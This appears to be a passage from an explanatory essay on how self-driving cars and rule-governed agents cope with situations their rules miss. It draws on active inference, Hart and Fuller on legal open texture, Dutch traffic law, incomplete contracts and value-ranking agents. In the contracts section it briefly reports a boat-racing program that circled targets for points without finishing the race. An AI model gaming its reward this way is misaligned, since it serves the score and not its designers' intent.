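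Without the helpful driver, surprise would also fail to detect the four cases. The pedestrian and the officer at the roadside don't change the observations, the British road produces the same observations as condition 2, and a distant siren is no more surprising than a near one. To register a person in the road as unexpected, the car would need input closer to a raw camera image, which its categories might fail to explain.

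Ordinary events can also be improbable. In a normal situation, any particular ten-step sequence with exactly two false alarms has a probability of only about 0.5%, yet about a quarter of all ten-step runs contain exactly two. So an engineer would have to compare surprise with its usual level before treating it as a warning.

### Learning the numbers

Learning the numbers in the tables would help with grade-one novelty, because better numbers would improve the car's behaviour across combinations the model already covers. Learning could also settle a grade-two conflict if the car met it repeatedly and each choice led to outcomes the car had preferences about, but it would not help the first time the car met the conflict.

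Learning can also make the car worse, even when what it learns is accurate, because honking is the only thing that deters it from crossing. Suppose the designer gives the expectation of honking the weight of ten past observations, and the car then crosses solid lines on empty roads at night, when nobody is there to honk. After 20 silent crossings, it expects honking with probability 10/30, or one third. The expected cost of honking falls from 3 to 1, which equals the value of the target lane in a normal situation. After a few more silent crossings, the car prefers to cross.

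The car's mistake about the distant siren is harder to correct. The car learns from the states it believes it was in, so when it hears a siren from a parallel street and infers an emergency, it records another case of a siren during an emergency. None of its other observations depends on whether there is an emergency, so nothing contradicts the inference, and the car would become more confident in its mistake.

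Constant and colleagues mention the alternative of adjusting preferences to match how often people are seen crossing. The car would then not rely on honking, but it would learn local custom, and drivers often break the law. Learning the numbers doesn't reach grade three in either case, because the tables contain no numbers for a pedestrian or an officer.

### Learning new states

Structure learning goes further by changing the list of states. For example, in *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning* (2020), Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues gave an agent spare hidden states with no assigned meaning, which it could use when it met something its existing concepts did not explain. A second process could remove a new state if a simpler model explained the observations equally well.

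Suppose the car's model had a spare state, so that the situation could be "normal", "emergency" or "unknown", but could not change from one to another. Under "unknown", the model gives a siren a probability of 0.5 at each step. If the siren then alternates between on and off, each on-off pair has a probability of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.11, under both "normal" and "emergency", and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, under "unknown". Each pair therefore multiplies the odds of "unknown" by about 2.3. If the probability of "unknown" started at 1%, it would reach 59% after six pairs.

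This takes 12 observations, which is longer than a run of the simulation, and it works only because the car can hear the siren, since spare states do not add sensors. The pedestrian and the officer change none of the four observations, so the car would have no reason to use a spare state for either of them.

With a camera, the car might learn to recognise a person in uniform with a raised arm, a grade-three fact that the designer had not listed. But it would have no preferences about this new state, because nothing in the gesture's appearance shows that drivers must obey it. If the designer had included a suitable unpleasant outcome, the car might eventually associate it with ignoring the gesture. Learner drivers rarely have to discover the rule this way, because somebody tells them or they read it.

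### Reading the law

Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, propose that a car should get its rules from legal texts. They imagine a manufacturer that sells the same car in France, Australia and the United States. Writing each country's law into the software by hand would take a lot of work, so they would have a language model convert the statutes.

The language model turns each legal rule into a decision path made up of evidence, criteria and a consequence. If the evidence establishes the criteria, the consequence follows. A person can read the path and check which criteria the car considered, even though the language model that wrote it is opaque.

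The example is section 38750(b) of the California Vehicle Code, which covers the testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads. Its criteria include five million dollars of insurance or equivalent cover, and a driver with the right class of licence who is in the driver's seat and able to take over. The car has to decide whether it may start its engine.

A Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, handles doubt about the facts. In the example, the car starts with a 30% probability that it is on a public road. One piece of evidence, with a likelihood of 0.8 if the road is public and 0.2 if it is not, raises this to 63%. A second, with likelihoods of 0.55 and 0.45, raises it to 68%. The car then treats the more probable answer as established and applies the rule. Constant, Westermann and colleagues compare this with the civil standard of proof, and leave open whether people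 would accept a car that acts on less than full certainty.

The learning step in the example is fragile because the starting numbers have the weight of only one observation. A single sensor reading, such as a road sign, raises the likelihood of the second piece of evidence from 0.1 to 0.55. A working system would presumably give the starting numbers more weight.

The evidence that language models can do the conversion comes from a 2023 study by Janatian and colleagues, which *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* summarises. They asked GPT-4 to convert 40 articles of legislation into decision paths and compared the results with paths made by people. For 60% of the articles, they judged GPT-4's path equivalent or preferred it. For 90%, they considered it perfect or in need of only slight changes. Because of their age, these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. They also concern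 paths for a legal advice tool, where experts could correct a mistake before anyone relied on it.

Constant, Westermann and colleagues accept that an expert would probably have to check each path. They also suggest that the manufacturer would not have to update its cars' software or retrain them after a change in the law. It is hard to have both, because the car would have to wait for an expert to approve the new path, and without that check a faulty path could go straight into use.

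Reading the law would help most with the border case. A car that converted the Highway Code on arriving in Britain would acquire the condition that drivers must comply with traffic signs while making way. This is grade-three novelty, because the model lacked that rule. Reading the law could also resolve a grade-two conflict if the text stated which rule prevailed. Sartor and Wyner's modular design, which lets a car switch between countries' rules, would have the same benefit for any country whose rules someone had already encoded.

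The text could also reveal missing facts. Rule 219 mentions the emergency vehicle's route and the danger to pedestrians as well as compliance with signs. An accurate conversion of that rule alone would therefore list three of the four things the simulated car lacks, and converting rule 210 would add at least one kind of person whose signals drivers must obey.

However, listing a criterion does not enable the car to apply it. The car would still need evidence of where the ambulance was going and a way to decide what counts as the "appropriate action" that rule 219 requires. Constant, Westermann and colleagues acknowledge that legal criteria are often vague and need human interpretation. Their network can assign a probability to "this is a public road" because a designer has specified which evidence bears on it and how strongly. Someone or something would have to do the same for a criterion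 extracted from a new statute, and they do this for only one criterion in their worked example.

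## Why legal rules run out, and how far priority rules help

The simulated car's designers left gaps in its model that they could have filled by adding a variable for pedestrians or a column for Britain. Legal philosophers have argued that even a more thorough designer would miss some situations, because the law the designer is copying also has gaps.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known version of the argument comes from the legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but people could argue about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. Nobody can deduce the answer to a penumbral case from the rule, because logic can show what follows if roller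 skates count as vehicles, but not whether they do. Somebody has to decide, and Hart thought that deciding rationally meant considering the social aims involved.

Hart also described how a judge might get this wrong, and his description closely fits a hand-specified agent. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out a few of its features and treats them as a definition. If the features are that it normally travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself, then an electric toy car that a child can sit in counts as a vehicle and a bicycle does not, whatever the rule's purpose. Hart doubted that real judges were ever quite this mechanical. A programmer who needs a yes-or-no variable called "vehicle" has less choice, because the program must have a test it can run.

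Part of the penumbra is ordinary vagueness. If drivers must turn on their lights after dark, the rule is unclear at dusk, but everyone knows this beforehand and a designer can pick a light level. Open texture is a different problem, although Schauer (2008) points out in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that lawyers often use the term as a synonym for vagueness. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced the idea, meant that even a precise term can become unclear when something unexpected happens. Schauer illustrates it with J.L. Austin's example of a bird that meets every criterion for being a goldfinch and then explodes. In traffic law, even a term as precise as "red light" becomes unclear when a power cut leaves the signal dark. Careful drafting can reduce vagueness but cannot remove open texture, because drafters can only be precise about cases they have thought of.

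Some rules have hardly any core. Until a court struck it down in 1998, a Montana rule required drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent" about their speed. No self-driving car could have followed that rule unless its designer had made up a numerical speed limit.

### A truck on a pedestal

Hart's account leaves the core of a rule intact, so a designer who accepted it could program the plain cases and have the car ask for help with the rest. Fuller, in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that even in plain cases nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose. He asked what the park rule would mean for a group of patriots who wanted to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out.

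Schauer considers another of Fuller's examples stronger. A railway station forbids sleeping so that people won't live there, and a tired passenger falls asleep while waiting for a delayed train. The passenger has certainly done what the rule forbids, whereas it is debatable whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle.

If Fuller is right, a machine has a harder problem than Hart's penumbra suggests. A penumbral case may look odd, but the sleeping passenger looks like a textbook violation, so a program that checks for sleep will find one and have no basis for treating the case differently. Similarly, a car at a traffic light that has jammed on red detects an ordinary red light. Nothing in its input indicates a fault unless its designer thought to include the time spent waiting.

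A designer can give the agent the purposes of rules as well as the rules themselves, and some researchers have built agents that rank the values rules serve. But the designer still has to work out what each rule's purpose is. Schauer notes that Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see in a law, which may differ from what its drafters had in mind. The designer therefore cannot establish a law's purpose by looking up the drafters' records.

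### The case for following the rule anyway

Schauer accepts Fuller's examples but draws a different conclusion. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. Words therefore have meanings that do not depend on the rule's purpose, and following those meanings sometimes leads to a bad result.

A legal system then has to decide who may correct the result. Common-law judges may change a judge-made rule when it produces a silly outcome. Hart, in a later book, came close to treating this openness to new exceptions as a feature of all rules, which Schauer considers a mistake. A system can also refuse to let judges, bureaucrats and police officers rewrite its rules, because they may be wrong about what is best. It then has to accept some bad results.

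The argument looks even stronger for machines. An engineer who has limited trust in a police officer's judgement has less reason to trust a car's, and a badly judged exception to a rule could affect every car that runs the same software. Other drivers also need to be able to predict what a car will do. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Goodall in which automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when the vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. That finding supports predictable driving more than strict obedience, since a car that stops exactly where the rule requires may surprise drivers who don't stop there themselves.

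Schauer's defence is also limited to cases where a rule gives a clear but bad answer. It does not tell a driver what to do when two rules conflict, and it does not excuse a car whose software lacks the rule that applies. The simulated car that drove past a police officer's signal, for example, would be breaking the law while following its own rules.

### What the general principles settle

When rules conflict, lawyers use three general preferences, often known by their Latin names. Under *lex specialis*, the more specific rule prevails. Under *lex posterior*, the later rule prevails. Under *lex superior*, a rule from a higher source, such as a statute, prevails over one from a lower source, such as a ministerial regulation. These preferences are attractive to a designer because they can apply to two rules that nobody has ever compared. If they always determined which rule prevails, they would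 eliminate grade-two conflicts.

Dutch traffic law is a good test because its drafters included rules for resolving conflicts. Its two main texts are the Road Traffic Act 1994 and the subordinate Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990. Under the Regulations, traffic signs prevail over general rules, temporary signs over permanent ones, and traffic lights over signs about giving way. If two speed limits conflict, the lower one applies. Under Article 84, instructions from police officers and other authorised officials prevail over both signs and rules.

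The drafters also deliberately separated general rules from exceptions, which makes *lex specialis* easy to apply. Drivers at a junction must give way to traffic from the right, but all drivers must give way to trams. The tram rule is more specific, so a tram approaching from the left goes first. A car that could recognise trams and apply the principle would give way even if its designer had never considered a tram coming from the left.

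The same principle fails when an officer orders a car to stop in the middle of a junction. One article forbids drivers to block junctions and another requires them to follow officials' instructions. Neither rule is a special case of the other, and neither outranks the other because both are in the same Regulations. Article 84 resolves the conflict in favour of the officer, but it can do so only because the drafters anticipated that instructions and rules would clash and wrote a priority specifically for instructions.

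The written priorities did not cover every clash. Article 54 requires drivers performing a special manoeuvre, such as reversing or pulling out of an entrance, to give way to all other traffic. If a driver pulls out from the right, however, the ordinary priority rule may give that driver priority, and the legislation did not specify which rule prevailed. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that Article 54 overrides the other priority rules. Until then, even a perfect copy of the legislation would have contained a grade-two gap. After the ruling, a designer could close the gap with one line of code.

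### An exception for danger

Article 5 of the Act more broadly prohibits behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede other traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions. It also creates an implicit exception to every rule in the Regulations, so a driver need not obey a rule if doing so would cause danger or obstruction. The Act outranks the Regulations, so *lex superior* gives Article 5 priority.

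In theory, these principles are what a car needs in a situation nobody foresaw, but the designer would have to choose an order for the principles themselves. Article 5 ranks above a rule about lane position but is also far more general, so *lex superior* gives priority to Article 5 while *lex specialis* gives priority to the lane rule. A program that checked for specificity first would follow the lane rule and drive into the danger.

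The car would also need to recognise danger. The model built by Constant and colleagues does not include collisions, so adding Article 5 to its rules would change nothing. Even a car that predicted collisions well would have to weigh them against obstruction, which the same article forbids. Google had capped the speed of one of its test cars for safety reasons, and police in California stopped the car when it was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with traffic queued behind it.

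Article 5 reopens the case of the officer at the junction, because a car that stops there on the officer's orders is impeding traffic. Article 84 does not settle the conflict, because it ranks instructions above the rules in the Regulations, and Article 5 is in the Act. The Act's own duty to obey officials, in Article 12, has the same rank as Article 5 and belongs to the same statute, and neither article is plainly the more specific. On the wording alone, then, all three principles leave the matter open. A Dutch court would presumably side with the driver who obeyed. Most drivers would expect that because they know why police officers direct traffic, and no priority principle includes that knowledge.

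### Terms without a test

Priorities only help once the car has determined which rules apply, which requires interpreting their terms. The Dutch Regulations are concrete by legal standards, because drivers have to coordinate quickly and cannot reason from first principles, but they still contain several open-textured terms. The table lists the main ones, each with an invented test that a designer might program and a case in which that test would give the wrong result.

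| Term in the Regulations | Where it matters | A test a designer might use | A case the test gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "As much as possible" | Keeping right, or moving over before a turn | Stay within half a metre of the edge line | Somebody is opening the door of a parked car |
| "Threat of danger" | Sounding the horn or flashing the lights | A collision is less than three seconds away | A child is about to run after a ball |
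| "Emergency" | Using the hard shoulder of a motorway | The engine reports a fault | A lorry ahead is shedding its load |
| "Unnecessary noise" | Driving in general | Keep below a set volume | The engine idles all night under a bedroom window |
| "Serious inhibition of visibility" | Choosing which lights to use | Visibility is below 200 metres | Spray from a lorry hides the car for seconds at a time |

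The Act adds some broader terms, including danger, impeding traffic, fault and serious bodily harm. Other terms are clear to people but hard to apply using a sensor. For example, road users must not cut across a motorised funeral procession, and drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty.

A designer can avoid much of this problem by having the car rely on "emergency" only in clear cases. For example, the car could use the hard shoulder only when its engine fails, so the designer would not have to define what else qualifies. This works well for permissions, because a car can usually decline to use one, but less well for duties. A car that could not identify which pedestrians move with difficulty might stop for all of them, but it would then hold up traffic and risk breaching Article 5.

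Civil liability extends the duties further. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the accident was due to *force majeure* (circumstances beyond the driver's control). Courts seldom accept that defence, because they expect motorists to anticipate other people's mistakes, including a cyclist who suddenly crosses the road. One court remarked that riding without lights after dark is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. The owner of a car that obeyed every specific rule could therefore still be liable because its designer had not considered how cyclists in Amsterdam behave.

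### Regimenting, reasoning and training

Engineers can try to make a car obey the law by ruling out unlawful behaviour before release (regimentation), by having the car reason about the law while driving, or by training it on examples until it behaves lawfully. All three need a formal statement of the law. Whether an act is lawful depends on how several rules rank against each other, so engineers cannot check a design by matching each behaviour to a single article.

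The guarantee that regimentation offers covers only inputs that the engineers can predict, which limits its value on an open road.

Reasoning handles the structure of the law best. Existing logics can represent exceptions and priorities, and a program can convert one into the other. For instance, the duty to keep right becomes "keep to the rightmost lane unless an exception applies", with exceptions for traffic jams on motorways and for an official who directs the car elsewhere. The program can then reach a firm conclusion by treating its list of exceptions as complete, but this excludes any exception that nobody has written down. The logic cannot detect when a new exception is needed or determine what counts as danger.

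Lawyers would turn to past cases for both problems, and researchers have written programs that do the same. Some of the most influential of these programs were designed to help lawyers find arguments for either side, whereas a car needs one answer quickly. The Dutch decisions on traffic liability are also too few and too varied to be turned into reliable instructions for a car.

Training a car on examples avoids the need to define every term, so it is attractive for tasks like recognising a funeral procession. But engineers can check the result only by testing the car, and Reed and colleagues doubt that training would be enough, because collisions are rare and no set of examples can include every kind. They also argue that the car would not learn the reasons behind the behaviour in its examples, so it would have no principles to apply in a new situation. Their paper is from 2021, and whether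 today's learning systems have this weakness is an empirical question.

None of the three approaches reliably handles situations outside the rules or examples it was given. It may be more practical for government, manufacturers and insurers to agree on standards, such as exactly when a car may use the hard shoulder. Designers would not each have to invent their own definition of "emergency", and more people would be looking for missing cases. However, the standards would still be a list, and could still omit situations that nobody foresaw.

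### Contracts and reward functions

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. This agreement is less complete than it looks, because the parties probably did not intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane had destroyed the crop.

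Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such contracts with reward functions, which assign a value to each action an artificial agent could take in each state of the world. The simulated car's preference table does a similar job. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and the program learned to score well by circling the targets without finishing the race. They argue that mistakes like this have the same causes as gaps in contracts. People cannot think of every contingency, and working out the terms takes time and money. Some things are also impossible to specify, either because a court could not verify them or because engineers do not know how to make a machine learn them.

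A sensible designer will leave some gaps on purpose because filling them costs money. Suppose that working out the right behaviour for a rare situation costs €10,000, and that each time a car meets the situation unprepared, the delay costs €100. The work saves money only if the situation occurs more than 100 times while the cars are in use, so if it is likely to occur 50 times, leaving it out is cheaper. If the likely result is a death instead of a delay, the work is worth doing even for one occurrence, but the designer can make this calculation only for a situation they know about.

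It is sometimes better to leave a question open, even when a rule would be easy to draft. Parties to a contract may do this because they expect to know more later, or because a court will be better placed to answer the question. Legislators do much the same when they write "danger" and leave judges to decide what it covers. This approach is less suitable for a self-driving car, which has to act before any judge can fill the gap.

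Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are most interested in how people manage with incomplete contracts. They imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room. One day a vase is in her path. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around this one because she understands that the agreement includes an implied term against breaking things. Courts, her reputation and her guilt support that term. A robot with the same contract as its reward function would knock the vase over.

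A hired driver would obey a police officer's signal even if the contract didn't mention it, just as the worker avoids the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for machines will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function. They want machines that can work out what the surrounding norms require, and they consider copying a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. They offer this as a research programme, not a working design.

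### How common the gaps are

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their argument, like Waismann's and Fuller's, gives good grounds for "unavoidable". But "routine" is a claim about frequency, which none of these writers measured. A single odd case, such as a goldfinch that explodes, is enough to show that a definition has a gap, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

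Hart warned against becoming preoccupied with the penumbra, as he thought the American legal realists had. They stressed how often rules fail to decide cases. But disputes that reach the higher courts are a skewed sample, because people rarely pay lawyers to argue about clear cases. Karl Llewellyn, one of the realists, conceded this. According to Schauer, he said that litigated cases are to ordinary disputes as sleeping sickness is to normal life. Most situations a car meets in traffic are probably just as ordinary, and traffic law is more precise than most law.

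A car can meet unforeseen situations often even if each kind is rare. If there are 10,000 kinds and the car meets each kind once in 10 million kilometres, it will meet one of them every 1,000 kilometres on average. If there are only 100 kinds, it will meet one every 100,000 kilometres. A designer cannot learn from philosophy or economics which figure is closer to the truth.

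## Agents that rank the purposes behind rules

Fuller's examples of the sleeping passenger and the truck on a pedestal suggest that an agent needs to know what a rule is for. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, propose giving agents that knowledge. Their agent has a ranked list of values, meaning purposes such as safety, health or liberty. It can break a rule if following it would damage the values that the rule serves, and the ranking also helps the agent choose how to do so.

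Bench-Capon and Modgil argue for this with a variation on Hart's ban on vehicles in the park. Suppose the park authorities put up bollards. An engineer can prove that no vehicle will get in, but the proof covers only the situations in the engineer's model. If somebody has a heart attack in the park, the bollards keep the ambulance out, and a measure meant to protect park users harms one of them. Replacing the bollards with a fine would let the ambulance in but discourage its driver from entering. Bench-Capon and Modgil think agents that reason about values could "deal with unforeseen situations" like this one.

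### States, joint actions and labels

The agent represents its surroundings as a transition system with values. Each state in this system describes the situation as a short list of facts. A joint action combines one action by each participant and determines which state comes next, so the result of pulling out, for example, depends on what the oncoming driver does. The participants need not be cooperating, so two drivers who collide have performed a joint action.

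Labels record how each transition between states affects each value. Bench-Capon and Modgil define them with a function:

δ : Q × Q × V → {+, −, =}

Q is the set of states and V is the set of values. For any starting state, resulting state and value, δ gives a plus if the transition promotes the value, a minus if it demotes the value, and an equals sign if it does not affect it.

The agent turns these labels into arguments. "Pull out, because that promotes my progress" is an argument for an action, and "stay in lane, because pulling out may demote my safety" attacks it. The attack succeeds only if the agent ranks its value at least as high as the value behind the argument it attacks. An agent that ranks safety above progress will therefore stay in lane, while one that ranks progress higher will pull out.

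The simulated car with the siren had a separate set of preferences for each context. A value-ranking agent uses the same ranking in every context, and its behaviour changes because its actions have different effects in different states.

### A parked car and an oncoming driver

Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate the method with the British rule that drivers must keep to the left. The rule helps prevent collisions, so it serves both progress and safety. They point out that drivers break it on every journey to get past parked cars, roadworks and cyclists.

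They describe each state with four digits:

- The obstruction is absent (0), slow-moving (1) or stationary (2).
- The oncoming vehicle is absent (0), able to stop safely (1) or unable to stop (2).
- The agent's own car can stop safely (0) or cannot (1).
- There has been no collision (0), or there has been one (1, with a note of what hit what).

In state 2100, therefore, the obstruction is stationary, the agent's car and the oncoming car can both stop, and there has been no collision so far. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions. The agent considers five values: its own progress and safety, the oncoming driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

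The table groups the 25 joint actions by their effects. For the actions that keep the car on the left, the table gives only the effects on the agent's own values.

| Own car | Obeys the rule | Oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Yes | Does anything | Own progress and safety |
| Stops | Yes | Does anything | Own progress |
| Changes lane | No | Continues or slows down | Progress and safety of both drivers |
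| Changes lane | No | Stops | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Changes lane | No | Changes lane | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
| Changes lane | No | Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | No | Does anything | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

Every way of obeying the rule demotes at least one of the values it serves. If the car continues or only slows down, it hits the obstruction. If it stops, nobody gets hurt, but it makes no progress, and an obstruction such as a parked car may stay there all day.

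Changing lane works only if the oncoming driver stops. If that driver continues or just slows down, the two cars collide head-on. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that a reckless driver might gamble on the other driver being less reckless. They expect most people to obey the rule here and wait.

The gamble also achieves little, because if the oncoming driver does stop, the delay only passes from one driver to the other. An agent that gave equal weight to both drivers' progress would have no reason to take the risk. The gamble becomes worse if many cars run the same software. A car programmed to put its own progress first would pull out on the assumption that the oncoming car will stop, but an oncoming car with the same ranking would keep going.

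If there is no oncoming vehicle, the state is 2000 and only the car's own five actions matter. Continuing and slowing down still lead to a collision, stopping hinders progress, and mounting the pavement endangers any pedestrians. Changing lane now demotes nothing, so it is the best choice even though it breaks the rule.

Passing a parked car is arguably not a violation, since the Dutch version of the rule, for instance, requires drivers to keep right only "as much as possible". A designer could easily omit that qualification when coding the rule, but a value-ranking agent would still pass the car.

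The ranking makes no difference when the road is clear. Changing lane demotes none of the five values, while every alternative demotes or threatens at least one, so the agent changes lane whether safety or progress ranks first. It finds the right exception because the designer has labelled the transitions correctly. The ranking matters only when every action demotes or threatens at least one value, as in state 2100.

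### What the ranking can settle

The method does handle grade-one novelty, which is a new combination of familiar facts. In state 1200, the obstruction is a slow cyclist and the oncoming lorry cannot stop. Changing lane would cause a head-on collision, while slowing down would only reduce progress. An agent that puts safety first will follow the cyclist, even if nobody wrote a rule for cyclists and lorries together.

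The older BOID design, with its fixed order between obligations and desires, would do worse. An agent that put obligations first would wait behind the parked car even on a clear road. An agent that put desires first, and wanted only to make progress, would pull out into oncoming traffic. *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making* (Criado, Argente and colleagues, 2013) reviewed such agents and concluded that fixed orders suit controlled environments with foreseeable situations. A value ranking is also fixed, but it ranks effects, so the same ranking can lead the car to keep the rule in one state and break it in another.

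Criado and colleagues have a different solution, which they illustrate with a route-planning program whose user may be willing to break some traffic rules. The user could specify how willing they are to obey each rule, but would have to do this again whenever the rules changed or the journey entered another region. Criado and colleagues instead give the agent general functions that weigh self-interest, enforcement and emotions such as shame. These functions make the agent behave more like its user, but it may keep left for reasons unrelated to preventing collisions.

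Ranking values also makes grade-two conflicts easier to settle. Prioritising every pair among 50 rules would require a designer to consider 1,225 pairs, whereas five values form only 10. If the designer has ranked the values at stake in a particular case, the agent can prioritise one rule over another even if nobody has compared the two.

But the values can conflict too. In state 2210, the car's brakes fail and the oncoming car cannot stop either. Staying in lane injures the car's occupants, changing lane injures people in both cars, and mounting the pavement may injure pedestrians. Ranking safety above progress does not determine which action the car should take, because the designer also has to decide whose safety comes first.

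The labels also show only whether a transition demotes a value, not by how much. When a transition affects several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil simplify by comparing only the highest-ranked one. In state 2210, a car that put its own occupants' safety first would treat hitting the parked car and hitting the oncoming one as equally bad, since both demote that value. Bench-Capon and Modgil mention comparing sets of values and degrees of promotion as possible extensions, but say that both need further work.

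Small risks expose the same weakness. If any chance of injury counts as demoting safety, an agent that puts safety first can hardly drive at all, since a child might run out from behind any parked car. To let the agent ignore small chances, the designer has to set a threshold. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest that the agent could calculate expected values instead, but this requires numbers, which a ranking does not contain. For example, if stopping loses 1 point and a head-on collision loses 10,000, pulling out is worthwhile only when the chance of a collision is below 1 in 10,000.

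### Wet tar in the other lane

Suppose a car is parked on the left of a clear road and workers have just covered the right-hand lane with wet tar. None of the four digits describes the road surface, so the agent still classifies the situation as state 2000. According to its labels, changing lane demotes nothing, so the agent's car pulls out, loses its grip and slides off the road.

Ranking safety higher would not help, because the labels show no threat to safety. The agent may have the right values, but its description of the road leaves out the tar. Bench-Capon and Modgil found the same weakness in the proof about the bollards. To let the ambulance into the park, a value-ranking agent would need a state in which somebody is having a heart attack, and a label showing that keeping the ambulance out endangers that person.

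Driving over the tar might also do the car no harm but spoil a day's work by the road crew. Even an agent that predicted the damage perfectly would have no reason to stay out of the lane, since all five of its values concern progress and safety. It would need another value for other people's property.

A designer who thinks of tar can add a digit for the surface. As with the siren car's preference table, each added yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, but here the designer need not write each label by hand. A single instruction that any transition ending in a collision demotes the safety of those involved would cover a large share of the labels, including cases the designer never examined individually. Predicting which actions end in a collision is harder, and a car that pulls into wet tar fails at this prediction, before it applies any labels.

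Better-chosen facts would also help the agent generalise. The digit for whether the car can stop safely covers many causes, including worn brakes, ice and a heavy load. If another part of the car measures its grip on the road, this digit can be correct even when the designer never considered the cause. Similarly, a digit for whether the other lane is safe to drive on could cover tar, broken glass and a sinkhole. But another component would have to recognise that the lane was unsafe, so generalisation would depend on that component.

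New information could enter the method through objections to the agent's description of the current state or its prediction of an action's consequences. For example, a passenger could shout that the lane is full of tar. The agent could not raise this objection itself, because it derives its arguments from a transition system that does not include tar. It could use the passenger's warning only if it had some way to add new facts.

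Bench-Capon and Modgil worked through the traffic example on paper, using only a fragment of the full model, and did not test a driving agent. They leave for future work the question of how to apply a value ordering to situations that differ from those it came from. They also expect that a full design may need to combine value-based reasoning with other logics and numerical methods.

### Which orderings are acceptable

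A designer also has to choose the ranking. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that it should be acceptable to the society in which the agents will act, and that more than one ranking may qualify. For example, an ant promises to pay a grasshopper for singing all summer, but then the harvest fails. The ant can keep its promise and starve, or break it and let the grasshopper starve. Bench-Capon and Modgil consider either choice justifiable, but they would not accept a ranking that let the ant refuse payment when it had food to spare.

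Court decisions can show how a society ranks its values, since judges often express a preference between values when they decide a hard case. A program called AGATHA searches for the ordering that best explains a set of decisions. Bench-Capon and Modgil prefer such methods to machine learning from large sets of cases, because they think machine learning is suited to finding rules but not exceptions. A learned rule gets its authority from the number of examples that support it, but in law a single decision by the right court can create an exception.

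Bench-Capon and Modgil also recommend stories as a source of value rankings, because fables and parables make the approved choice clear. They represent their two examples with the same transition system, but the examples conflict. In Aesop's fable, the ant refuses to feed the idle grasshopper, which fits a ranking of justice above mercy. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, the father takes back the son who wasted his inheritance, which fits the reverse. So somebody still has to decide which story a machine should follow.

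A widespread ordering can also be unfair. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in their account of how norms develop, describe a feudal society that values deference, which poorer people promote by working and by handing over food on demand. An agent that copied that society's ordering would help keep poorer people subordinate. The problem is milder for traffic, since few people would openly rank progress above safety, but people may disagree about how much delay to accept to avoid a small risk.

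### Rules as preferences with other things equal

Boer, van Engers and Winkels (2005) take a related approach in *Mixing Legal and Non-legal Norms*. They argue that legal norms are often best understood as preferences that hold when other things are equal (*ceteris paribus*). On this view, the rule against crossing a solid line expresses a preference for staying in lane over crossing when the two situations are otherwise the same.

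This gives a clear account of conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule forbids crossing a solid line and another forbids holding up an ambulance. Of the four possible outcomes, the best is to stay in lane while the ambulance gets past, and the worst is to cross the line and still hold it up. The other two are crossing the line to let the ambulance past, and staying in lane and holding it up. These two differ both in whether the driver crosses the line and in whether the ambulance is held up, so neither rule ranks one above the other.

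On a narrow road, those two middle outcomes may be the only ones available. The rules do not contradict each other, because each compares outcomes only when everything else is the same, but they also do not determine which outcome the driver should choose. This is a grade-two conflict, and the driver needs a further preference, such as a value ranking, to resolve it.

Boer and colleagues also apply their account to contrary-to-duty obligations, which are rules about what to do once another rule has been broken. For example, a driver who has crossed a solid line should return to the left as soon as it is safe. Expressed as a preference, this rule ranks a brief crossing above a long one. An agent whose designer has deleted the action of crossing has no such guidance if it ends up on the wrong side of the line.

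*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the same kind of preference in CP-nets, diagrams that show which preferences depend on which facts. An obligation becomes a social preference for compliance over violation, and a liberty to act or not becomes indifference between the two. The paper also covers the difference between strong permission, which the law grants explicitly, and weak permission, which exists only because no rule forbids the act. This difference matters in unforeseen situations, because an agent cannot use a table of scores to distinguish acts that lawmakers chose to allow from acts they never considered if the table gives both a score of zero.

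The phrase "other things equal" appears to leave room for facts that nobody foresaw. If only one lane has wet tar, other things are not equal, and a preference between the lanes no longer settles which one to use. A person who sees the tar can recognise this, but a program whose states do not include the road surface cannot represent the tar and will apply the preference as usual.

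## Simulations of agents governed by explicit rules

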